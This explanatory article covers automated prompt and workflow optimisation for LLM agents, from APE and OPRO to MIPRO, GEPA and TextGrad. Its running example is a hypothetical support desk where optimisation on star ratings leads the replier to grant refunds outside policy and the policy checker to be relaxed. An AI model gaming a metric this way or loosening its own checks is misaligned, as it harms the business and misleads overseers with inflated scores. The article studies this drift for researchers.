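# Automated optimisation of LLM agent prompts and workflows, and how it can drift from intended behaviour

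## What does it mean to optimise an agent's instructions automatically?

Automated prompt optimisation means using software to write, test and select the instructions given to a large language model (LLM). A developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring the results. The software, called an optimiser, tries many wordings, usually written by a language model, and keeps the ones that score highest. Early work, in 2022 and 2023, optimised a single instruction for a single kind of question. Optimisers now also edit systems in which several models pass work to one another and call outside software, and some rewrite the program that connects the models.

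A model's system prompt is the standing set of instructions it receives before each task, covering its role, the rules that apply and the form the answer should take. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and the details the tool needs. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. A workflow is the program or graph that fixes which model calls and tools run, in what order, and what passes between them. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, which follow code paths set by a programmer, from agents, which direct their own process. Real systems mix the two, and a fixed workflow can use an agent for each step.

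### A support desk with two agents

A hypothetical online shop runs its support desk with two agents. The replier reads the customer's message, looks up the order and drafts an answer, which may include a refund. The policy checker compares the draft with the shop's refund policy (within thirty days, unopened goods only, human approval above £100) and either passes it or sends it back with a reason. A few lines of code run the replier and then the checker, allow at most two rounds of correction, send the answer, and call a tool to pay any refund the checker has passed. Afterwards, the customer rates the conversation from one to five stars.

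The shop's intended goal is correct help within its refund policy. What it measures is the stars.

A rollout is one run of this system on one customer's message, with the full record of its steps. The metric is the score that the optimiser tries to raise, here the average star rating rescaled from 0 to 1. Because outputs vary from run to run, this average is an estimate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the variation with an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

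Scores can also come from sources other than customers. Code can check an output quickly and cheaply, though it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Human experts give the most trusted verdicts but are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs, usually against a written rubric. It can handle open-ended answers, but its verdicts can change between runs, and Anthropic's guide advises developers to calibrate it against human graders. The guide's example evaluation of a refund conversation combines several of these methods. An LLM judge checks for empathy and a clear explanation, a database check confirms that the ticket is resolved, and a check on the tool calls confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100. The invented shop has none of these checks, and its star ratings would reflect the agent's empathy but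 not whether it kept to the refund limit.

The tasks need as much care as the score. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) uses the standard division into three sets. The optimiser writes new prompts using feedback from the training tasks, and the prompt that does best on the validation tasks is chosen. Held-out tasks are used only after that choice, to test whether the gain carries over. This test is needed because, among enough candidates, some will do well on the validation tasks by luck. An unbalanced set of tasks can also skew the result. Anthropic writes that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". For example, if every ticket in the shop's collection comes from a customer who deserves a refund, a prompt that always grants one will look perfect.

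### The problem, stated formally

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe systems of this kind with a compact notation:

$$\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$$

Here $M$ is the list of modules, each a language-model step. $C$ is the control flow, the code that determines when each module runs and what it receives. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the formats of the system's input and output. Each module $M_i$ has its own prompt $\pi_i$, its own input and output formats, and its weights $\theta_i$, the internal numbers the model learns in training. For the shop, $M_1$ is the replier, $M_2$ is the policy checker, and $C$ is the code that sends drafts back and forth between them. $\Pi$ stands for all the prompts together and $\Theta$ for all the weights.

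A task is a pair $(x, m)$, where $x$ is the input and $m$ is whatever the scorer needs, such as a correct answer or a rubric. The metric $\mu$ turns the system's output and $m$ into a number between 0 and 1. Agrawal and colleagues let both prompts and weights vary, because they want to compare prompt optimisers with weight training. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, holds the weights fixed, which gives the version that matters here:

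$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big] \quad \text{subject to at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

The goal is to find the prompts with the highest average score over $\mathcal{T}$, the whole range of tasks the system will be given, using at most $B$ rollouts. Optimising the workflow as well means letting $C$ vary alongside $\Pi$.

The average is over every task in $\mathcal{T}$, but the optimiser has only a finite sample, perhaps a few hundred old tickets, so it can only estimate the quantity it is supposed to maximise. The formula also uses $\mu$ in place of the intended goal.

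### The loop

Most optimisers approach the problem by going round a loop. For the shop, one turn might go like this:

1. Run the current prompts on a small batch of training tickets and save the rollouts.
2. Score each rollout with the metric, and collect any written feedback that comes with the score.
3. Diagnose the failures. The optimiser model, which writes the proposed changes and need not be the model that answers customers, reads the rollouts beside their scores. Suppose it finds that three customers gave two stars after the replier asked for an order number they had already typed.
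4. Propose a change, say a new line in the replier's prompt: look for an order number in the message before asking for one. The system with this new prompt is a candidate.
5. Test the candidate on the same batch, and if it beats its parent there, on the larger validation set.
6. Keep it or discard it, and go back to the start until the budget runs out.

At the end, the optimiser returns the candidate with the best validation score. The details differ a good deal between methods, and some skip the diagnosis.

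When an optimiser diagnoses a failure, it has to work out which component caused it. A two-star rating covers the whole conversation, so the cause could be a clumsy draft from the replier or an over-strict objection from the checker. The saved text often shows which it was. Agrawal and colleagues therefore extend the metric to return text as well as a score, for example the error message from a program that failed to compile.

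An optimised prompt can look very different from the original. In one of their question-answering systems, a module had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. Its original prompt was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and the summary. The optimised prompt fills most of a page, with an explanation that the missing documents usually concern a broader or related entity, a warning against paraphrasing the original question, and a worked example about the population of Madeira.

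Testing candidate prompts takes most of the compute. Chen counts 1,020 rollouts for a simple optimiser on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. Each of the 20 candidates takes 51 rollouts, counting one call to write the prompt and 50 rollouts to validate it.

### What can change and what stays fixed

Developers often use the word "harness" for everything around the model. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* it covers instructions, tools, routing, output requirements and validation checks. Nearly all of that is text or code, so an optimiser can in principle edit it:

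- the instructions in each system prompt;
- worked examples, meaning solved tasks that a developer or optimiser pastes into the prompt for the model to imitate;
- tool descriptions and settings, such as the text that explains the refund tool or the largest sum it will pay;
- memory, the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next;
- the workflow code, including how many rounds of correction the checker gets and whether there is a checker at all.

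When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, it spent more time on the agent's tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths until people changed the tool by hand to require absolute ones. Anthropic has also used held-out tasks to compare human-written versions of its internal Slack tools with versions that Claude optimised.

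The model weights stay fixed, and so, normally, do the metric, the set of tasks and the software behind each tool. The developer often has no access to the weights, but the other limits are choices about what the optimiser may change. The formula gives the policy checker no special protection. Its prompt is also in $\Pi$, so the search will favour a more lenient checker if that leads to more stars.

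### Why automate it, and how it began

Small changes of wording can have unpredictable effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested short opening phrases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L model. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%. A sentence that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", gave 49.4%. Finding these effects by hand is slow, and the findings go out of date. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for a software framework that includes several optimisers, notes that a phrasing which suits today's model may fail after the provider's next update, but a developer can run the optimiser again. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that a harness contains assumptions about what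 the model cannot do alone, and these become outdated as models improve. Relying on people also slows progress. According to OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, agent systems often stall after the prototype because humans have to diagnose each odd case.

The other route is weight training, for example by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to scores. Agrawal and colleagues say this usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts per new task. Many developers also cannot retrain the best models because they reach them only through a provider's interface, but they can always change the prompt.

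*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method that later work followed. APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it to infer the instruction that connects them. It collects about fifty candidate instructions, scores each by how often the target model answers correctly when following it, and selects the one with the highest score. On each of 24 small language tasks, the selected instruction equalled or beat the human-written one. An optional stage that generated variations on the best candidates helped so little that the team left it off by default.

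OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a method from Yang and colleagues, shows an optimiser model the twenty best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems, and asks for something better. The model writes eight new instructions at each step. On GSM8K, the search started from "Let's solve the problem" and eventually reached "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." That instruction scored 80.2% on the test problems, more than eight points above the best human-written phrase in the comparison. OPRO chose its winners by training accuracy, with no validation set by default, and those training scores need some discounting because they were often 5% to 20% higher than accuracy on the test problems.

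A prompt can also work well for only one model. APE found a longer phrase, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", that scored 43.0% on GSM8K with an older OpenAI model, compared with 40.7% for "Let's think step by step." When Yang and colleagues tried both phrases on PaLM 2-L, APE's scored thirteen points lower than the shorter one.

Neither method diagnosed why prompts failed. Yang and colleagues tried showing the optimiser model the problems that earlier prompts had failed on, but this made little difference, and they concluded that the failures alone gave too little information about their causes. Later optimisers are more complex. MIPRO searches over instructions and worked examples together, and GEPA has the optimiser model reflect on whole rollouts. It is unclear how much this added complexity helps. Chen compared GEPA with a simple propose-and-select search in the style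 of APE on six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-mini. The two methods tied on average accuracy, and the simple search used 1,761 rollouts per benchmark, compared with GEPA's 3,936. However, the comparison used only one run per method, and the results varied by benchmark. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA, for instance, while the simple search did better on instruction-following.

### When the score is not the goal

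Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The measure tracked the goal under the old behaviour, but trying to raise the measure changes that behaviour, so it may no longer track the goal.

Reward hacking means raising the metric by exploiting its faults, without serving the intended goal. For example, an agent that replies to customers might offer refunds in exchange for five-star ratings.

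The APE paper contains an early example of optimised prompts scoring well without achieving the intended goal. Zhou and colleagues optimised prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. One LLM judge scored truthfulness and another scored informativeness. The search found instructions that earned very high truthfulness scores by allowing answers such as "No comment", which are not false but are not useful either. The researchers could see this because they also measured informativeness. If they had measured only truthfulness, the instructions would have looked very successful.

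An optimiser can also write the metric into the prompt explicitly. The DSPy tutorial tunes a small model to write haiku, scored by code that checks syllable counts, use of the present tense and scarcity of adjectives and articles, among other things. The score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% of a larger model with no tuning. The starting prompt was one sentence. The optimised prompt contains rules against first-person pronouns and for few adjectives and minimal articles, which more or less restate the checklist in prose. This is how the method should work if the checklist is a fair account of a good haiku, but the optimiser has no way to test whether it is.

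The same thing at the support desk would cost money. Suppose an auditor could grade every conversation for correct help within policy, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the stars. The proxy gap is the metric's value minus the auditor's grade. Before optimisation, the stars average 0.78 and the auditor's grade averages 0.76, a gap of 0.02. After a few hundred rollouts, the replier's prompt has a line about resolving doubts in the customer's favour, and the checker's has one about not holding up replies over technicalities. The stars now average 0.90 and the auditor's grade averages 0.70, so the gap has grown to 0.20, while the optimiser's log shows a 0.12 gain in stars.

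## How do optimisers search for better prompts?

The support desk's optimiser only wrote new prompts and kept the ones that earned more stars. Evolutionary methods, MIPRO and GEPA all work this way, but they differ in how they generate new prompts and how they choose among them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) explains why both jobs are hard. There are far too many possible prompts to search blindly, and every extra module multiplies the number. The metric also scores only the finished run, so the score alone cannot show which module's change earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

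An optimiser model can copy an answer from a training task or a criterion from a rubric into the prompt it writes if it has read whole rollouts with the grader's comments attached, but not if it has read only old prompts.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of solutions, makes new ones by mixing and altering the old ones, and throws out the weakest. The usual versions alter each element of a solution independently, which works for lists of numbers and badly for sentences, because swapping words at random soon produces nonsense. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, got round this by having a language model do the mixing and altering, while ordinary code handles the scores. Their genetic version runs as follows:

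1. Start with a population of $N$ prompts, some written by people and some by a model, and score each on a development set, which does the job of validation tasks.
2. Draw two parents at random, giving better prompts a better chance.
3. Have the model perform crossover, which means writing one prompt that takes parts from both parents.
4. Have the model perform mutation, which means altering some of the result.
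5. Once there are $N$ children, score them, put them together with the $N$ existing prompts, and keep the best $N$ of the lot.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the top scorer.

Suppose two parent prompts for the support desk are "Look up the order, then answer politely" and "Check the refund policy and reply in two short paragraphs." Crossover might combine them into "Look up the order, check the refund policy and reply politely in two short paragraphs." Mutation might then turn that into "Find the order, consider the refund policy and send a warm, brief reply." The model has softened "check" to "consider" without being asked to, and the softer word will survive if the prompt containing it happens to earn more stars.

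The draw in step 2 uses a rule called roulette-wheel selection. A prompt with score $s_i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

The roulette wheel favours good prompts only slightly. If three prompts score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, their chances of being selected are 36%, 33% and 31%. So most of the selection pressure towards higher scores must come from discarding weaker prompts in step 5. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that roulette-wheel selection averaged 48.2 over two tasks, while choosing parents at random averaged 47.5.

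Guo and colleagues also built a second version based on differential evolution, which searches over vectors of numbers. The original algorithm takes three vectors and computes $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a} + F(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{c})$, adding the difference between $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, scaled by $F$, to $\mathbf{a}$. Guo and colleagues translated this arithmetic into instructions for a language model. The model finds the parts where two prompts from the population differ and rewrites only those parts. It then works the rewritten parts into the best prompt found so far and crosses the result with the prompt that is up for replacement. The new prompt replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

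Keeping the text that two surviving prompts share, and changing only the rest, makes sense if the shared text is probably useful. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, this restriction gave 75.6% accuracy, compared with 69.9% when the model could change everything. However, two prompts may share a line simply because both inherited it, so the restriction can also preserve a useless line, or a harmful one that the metric doesn't catch.

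In EvoPrompt, the optimiser model receives the parent prompts and instructions for combining them, but not the tasks, answers or scores, so it can copy only wording from earlier prompts. The metric still affects the result because it determines which prompts are kept. A phrase that leads the replier to hand out refunds can therefore spread through the population even though nothing in the optimiser model's input mentioned refunds or stars.

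The instructions for crossover and mutation never change in EvoPrompt. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, put those up for evolution as well:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P) \qquad\qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

$P$ is a task prompt, and $M$ is a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for changing task prompts, such as "Say that instruction again in another way." The plus sign joins two pieces of text. The first equation produces a new task prompt, and the second uses a hyper-mutation prompt $H$ to produce a new mutation-prompt.

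Promptbreeder evolves prompts in bundles, typically of two task prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model answers a question using the first task prompt, then applies the second to its own output to get the final answer. At each turn, the algorithm picks two bundles at random and compares their fitness, which it measures on 100 questions sampled from the training set. It then replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner.

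Promptbreeder alters prompts with one of nine operators, each equally likely to be picked. Some rewrite a single parent and some draw on several. One uses no parent. It gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as a new task prompt. This brings the search back to the original problem if the population has drifted away from it. Fernando and colleagues wanted a variety of operators so that their search would not stall as APE's extra rounds had.

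The search doesn't score mutation-prompts directly. A mutation-prompt survives when the task prompts in its bundle win, so a poor one can last a long time if those task prompts are good. Selection also doesn't require an explanation of why a prompt works. On the GSM8K maths problems, the best prompt without worked examples was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored higher than OPRO's prompt telling the model to take a deep breath. Reasoning about what the task requires probably wouldn't have led anyone to that prompt.

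Promptbreeder gives its optimiser model more input than EvoPrompt does: a description of the problem, a set of general "thinking styles", and one or more earlier prompts. The version with worked examples also includes solutions that reached a correct answer, so text derived from the training questions can end up in the finished prompt.

### MIPRO

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction PRoposal Optimizer), which writes all its candidate instructions and worked examples at the start. It then uses the rest of its budget to find out which ones work well together.

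MIPRO collects worked examples from the program's own successful runs, a procedure called bootstrapping. It runs the program on training tasks and saves each module's input and output. If the final result scores above a threshold, MIPRO treats every step of that run as a correct example for the module that produced it. At the support desk, a five-star conversation would yield one example of a good draft for the replier and one of a good verdict for the policy checker.

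Bootstrapping is convenient because nobody has to label the intermediate steps, but it assumes that every step in a high-scoring run is good, which isn't always true. If the replier wrongly refunded an opened kettle, the checker approved it and the delighted customer gave five stars, both steps would be added to the collection as examples to imitate. A threshold on the metric can't filter them out, because the run scored well.

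The examples can come from a different model than the one that will use them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues mostly had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, generate its own examples, but they used the stronger GPT-4o to generate them for two harder tasks.

MIPRO prompts a second model (GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments) to write several instructions for each module. The prompt contains background material, including a summary of patterns in the training data, a summary of what the program's code does, and some of the bootstrapped examples. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call providing this material grounding.

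The optimiser then chooses a combination of instructions and examples. MIPROv2, the version that comes with DSPy, follows the same three steps, and Agrawal and colleagues ran it with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples for each module. A program with two modules then has $18^4$, or 104,976, combinations. Each run used between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts, so MIPROv2 could test only a small fraction of the combinations, and on only a few tasks at a time.

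MIPRO uses a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in that needs less compute than the real test. The surrogate starts with every option equally likely to be good and updates those probabilities after each test. It is a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then looks for options that are common in the good group and rare in the rest.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The shop has three instructions for the replier (A, B and C), two sets of worked examples for the replier (1 and 2), and two instructions for the checker (X and Y). That makes twelve combinations, of which MIPRO has tried six, each on a small batch of tickets:

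| Trial | Replier's instruction | Replier's examples | Checker's instruction | Average stars on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | X | 0.62 |
| 2 | B | 1 | Y | 0.78 |
| 3 | C | 1 | X | 0.56 |
| 4 | A | 2 | X | 0.68 |
| 5 | B | 2 | X | 0.76 |
| 6 | C | 1 | Y | 0.64 |

Trials 2 and 5 are the good group. Instruction B appears in both and in none of the other four. The estimator adds one to every count so that it never rules out an option merely for lack of data. This gives B a share of 3/5 among the good trials and 1/7 among the rest, a ratio of 4.2. A and C each have a ratio of about 0.47. Example set 2 gets 1.5 and set 1 gets 0.75. The checker's instruction Y gets 1.5 and X gets 0.75.

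Multiplying the ratios gives the most promising combination: B with set 2 and Y, at $4.2 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 9.45$. It is not in the table. Nobody has tried it, and the estimator has picked it out by noticing which parts keep turning up in good company. MIPRO would probably test it next, and the result would go into the table as trial 7. (Probably, because the estimator samples its suggestions and so leaves some room for chance.)

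Multiplying the ratios is a simplification because it treats the three choices as independent. MIPRO uses a version that also models how choices interact. This matters, for example, if instruction Y only helps when the replier states the purchase date in its draft.

Scores on small batches are noisy, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.76 could easily be luck. So at regular intervals MIPRO scores the combinations with the best average so far on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those. The worked examples also came from the training set, so the winner's final score is probably too high. Agrawal and colleagues gave MIPROv2 separate validation tasks for this scoring.

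Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also considered simpler ways to assign credit. One was to change a single module at a time, which makes it clear where any gain came from. But this is slow, and some changes bring no gain until another module has improved too. They also extended OPRO to several modules by giving each module's instruction the score of the whole program, as if that module alone were responsible for it. This did roughly as well as MIPRO's instruction-only version, with each doing better on some tasks, so the surrogate is easier to justify by its efficiency than by its results.

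The surrogate can only choose from the candidate instructions it is given. If all eighteen instructions for the checker leave out the thirty-day limit, testing cannot add it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their optimisers could not work out the full rules of a complicated task without a handwritten starting prompt. They tested this on a variant of HotpotQA in which the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date, a place and so on. A few examples cannot convey rules like these, so the starting instruction had to state them. The same is true of the shop's £100 limit, because twenty worked examples of small refunds would fit equally well with having no limit.

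MIPRO gives its optimiser model summaries of the data and the program, along with examples of runs that scored well. The model gets no examples of failures, and it gets no feedback on its own instructions because it writes them all before the search for combinations begins. The main risk is that it copies whatever the high-scoring runs did, good or bad. A variant called MIPRO++ gives some idea of how much this material matters. It uses a surrogate to choose which examples to show the optimiser model, whether to include each summary, and which general tip about prompt-writing to add. Across tasks, the examples and the tip had the most influence on the final score. The data summary mattered a good deal on one logic task and very little on two retrieval tasks.

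### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) goes back to writing new prompts throughout the search, and it lets the optimiser model read what went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues divide the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and the optimiser model can read only the feedback set. The search begins with a pool containing only the original system, scored on every validation task. Each round follows the loop described for the support desk, but GEPA first picks a candidate from the pool (the rule for picking is the "Pareto" part) and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn. It runs the candidate on a minibatch of three feedback tasks, and the optimiser model rewrites only the chosen module's prompt. If the new candidate beats its parent on the same three tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

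With only three tasks in the batch, many useless changes would pass this first test. Suppose a rewrite makes no difference, and parent and child each succeed on any task 60% of the time, independently from run to run. The child would beat its parent on a batch of three about 34% of the time. These changes would then have to be filtered out in the full validation.

Full validation uses most of the rollouts. On HotpotQA, the minibatch test takes six rollouts, three each for the parent and child, while the validation set has 300 tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts there, enough for at most 22 full validations. Zhou and Cheng point out that the original loop also runs in sequence, so each round has to wait for the one before it. When the parent gets all three tasks right, there are no errors to work from, so the rollouts produce no new prompt. In Zhou and Cheng's variant, a candidate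 only has to pass the minibatch test to become a parent. Once the pool reaches 100 prompts, the search stops writing new ones and fully validates 20. Choosing those 20 at random did about as well as choosing them with a trained predictor.

### The Pareto rule on three candidates and four tasks

Agrawal and colleagues tried improving whichever candidate prompt had the best average score, but the search tended to get stuck. In one run it found a single improvement early, then used the rest of its budget without finding a better one.

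GEPA instead keeps any candidate that is best at something. Take three versions of the support desk and four validation tickets, again with invented scores:

| Candidate | Late parcel | Wrong size | Missing invoice | Angry customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

First, GEPA finds the top score on each ticket and notes which prompts achieved it. Prompt A scores highest on the late parcel and the missing invoice, A and B tie for the top score on the wrong size, and C scores highest on the angry customer.

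Next, it removes any candidate that another one dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates B because it equals B on two tickets and beats it on the other two, so B is removed even though it tied for first on one ticket. C stays because neither A nor B does as well on the angry customer's ticket. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.

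Finally, GEPA picks a parent at random, weighting each survivor by the number of tickets it leads. A leads three and C leads one, so GEPA has a 75% chance of picking A and a 25% chance of picking C.

A rule that always picks the best average would choose A every time. Beam search, another common method, keeps a fixed number of top scorers. With room for two, it would keep A and B, which are nearly the same, and drop C. GEPA drops B and keeps C, because C's prompt evidently contains something about angry customers that A's lacks, and a new prompt derived from C might keep that and also handle parcels. In tests with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's Pareto rule improved on the unoptimised system by about twice as much as either alternative did.

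But the rule uses only scores. If C got its 0.9 by calming the angry customer with a refund that the policy forbids, GEPA will still keep C in the pool because of that one ticket, and will keep generating new prompts from it. Choosing by average would have dropped C for its poor work on everything else. The rule therefore preserves tricks that work on only one kind of task, along with unusual good ideas. It also preserves lucky runs, since the score on a single ticket is noisy and the top prompt may have got there by chance.

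### Merging two lineages

After a while, different branches of the pool's family tree may have improved different modules. Agrawal and colleagues added an optional step to combine them. The step, called Merge, picks two candidates with a common ancestor, neither descended from the other, that both score at least as well as that ancestor overall. If one branch has rewritten the replier's prompt and the other has rewritten the checker's, the merged system uses both new prompts. If both branches have changed the same module, it uses the prompt from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging only copies existing prompts, so it doesn't use a language model. It happened at most five times in a run, and it improved GPT-4.1 mini's results on average but worsened Qwen3 8B's.

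When GEPA merges two branches, each component it combines was scored alongside a component that the merged system leaves out. For example, one branch might make the replier more generous while the old, strict checker still catches its excesses. The other might relax the checker while the old, cautious replier rarely gives it anything to catch. The merge would then pair the generous replier with the relaxed checker. GEPA tests the new pair before keeping it, but only against the metric. If that metric is customer satisfaction, the pair would probably score well, because customers would like the generous replies.

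### What GEPA's optimiser model reads

Of the four methods, GEPA gives its optimiser model the most information. For each task in the minibatch, the model gets the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any text the metric produced while computing the score. In the HotpotQA experiments, that text listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys detailed formatting instructions, it listed which instructions the answer had met and which it had broken. For a task that required keeping private details from an outside model, it broke the total score into separate scores for quality and leaked information. Human graders can also add notes.

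DSPy's tutorial recommends using a larger model for this job than for the task itself, since GEPA calls the larger model only a few times. The tutorial's haiku prompt ended up restating the scorer's checklist, which shows how directly feedback can turn into instructions.

GEPA does this kind of copying by design. Its standing instruction to the optimiser model is to find all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and put it into the new prompt, because the system may not have access to it later. The optimiser model is also instructed to include any general strategy that worked. This could be very useful for a shop's support desk, since the prompt might come to include the courier's usual delivery times or the name of the returns form. But the same instruction would also allow a fact that holds for only one training ticket, or the observation that customers who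 get a refund leave five stars. The optimiser model has no way to tell which of these the shop would want.

The optimiser model never reads the validation tasks, so it cannot copy their contents as it can with the training tasks, although validation scores still decide which candidates survive. Developers can remove this separation on purpose. Agrawal and colleagues put the same tasks in the training and validation sets when they used GEPA to write fast code for particular computer chips, because they wanted good solutions to those tasks and did not need the lessons to apply to others.

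GEPA can also find worse prompts if its metric is reversed. In one experiment, it was rewarded for prompts that made a model do worse on competition maths, provided the prompt still contained everything needed to solve the problems and did not contradict the task. The search found a prompt that mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it began ending its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the answer.

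### Every instruction is open to editing

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) compared twelve earlier optimisers, including EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, MIPROv2 and GEPA, and found that none of these four lets a user mark part of a prompt as off limits. None of the four penalises length either, so prompts can grow. Worked examples add the most length, and in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, MIPROv2's prompts were up to nine times as long as GEPA's.

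Acharya and colleagues had a reason to choose those columns for their table, since they were presenting a rival method that has both features. They may be slightly unfair to MIPRO on protected text. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe a prompt as a template with slots, and their optimiser fills only the slots for instructions and examples, leaving the rest unchanged. A developer could therefore move the refund policy from the instruction to the fixed part of the template. The optimiser could not then delete "human approval above £100", but it could still write, in the slot just above, that a good replier never keeps a customer waiting for approval.

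## What are textual gradients, and do they behave like gradients?

GEPA's optimiser model reads failed runs and writes a new prompt in one step. Other optimisers use two model calls, one to criticise the prompt and one to edit it in response. Researchers call the written criticism a textual gradient, after the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. If the analogy holds, following a criticism should reliably improve the prompt, and researchers can test this experimentally.

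A neural network computes its output from an input and its weights, and a loss function measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation works out, in one backward pass, how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a small rise in a weight $w$ raises an intermediate value $h$ by twice as much, and a small rise in $h$ raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by three times as much. The loss then rises six times as fast as $w$:

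$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w} = 3 \times 2 = 6$$

The gradient is the list of these rates for all the weights $\theta$. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

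### ProTeGi

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that imitates gradient descent in words. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and gives a language model the errors, four at a time. The model generates reasons the prompt could have led to those errors, and each reason is a textual gradient. A second call edits the prompt to fix the problem, and a third rewords the result. ProTeGi keeps the four best candidates for the next round. To limit the number of test runs needed to choose them, it tests every candidate briefly and then uses most of its remaining runs on the ones that look promising.

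Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks with GPT-3.5. Its prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the starting prompts, and 3.9% higher than those from a search that only reworded prompts. Performance peaked after about three rounds.

Some of the criticisms were poor. One task was to detect jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules. The model missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the edit changed the task to classifying whether a message was related to child grooming. Testing would probably eliminate the edited prompt, but only because the other examples were still labelled by whether they were jailbreak attacks.

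### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended ProTeGi's method of criticising a single prompt to systems with many parts. It treats each piece of text in the system, whether a prompt, a draft or a final answer, as a variable. The variables form a computation graph, with an arrow from each one to whatever the system produces from it. A step between variables can be a model call or ordinary software such as a simulator.

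The loss is text too. It might be a model's written evaluation of an answer, or the output of a program's tests. In the simplest system, a prompt leads to a prediction and the prediction leads to an evaluation. The backward pass then has two steps:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}(\text{Prediction},\ \text{Evaluation})$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Prediction},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}\right)$$

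$\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is a model call written in the notation of calculus, although nothing is differentiated. In the second equation, the model receives the prompt, the resulting prediction and the criticism of that prediction, and generates an explanation of how to improve the prompt.

A variable $v$ may feed into several later ones, called its successors. If these are $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the general rule collects one criticism from each:

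$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \{g_1, \dots, g_k\}, \qquad g_i = \nabla(v,\ w_i,\ \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_i)$$

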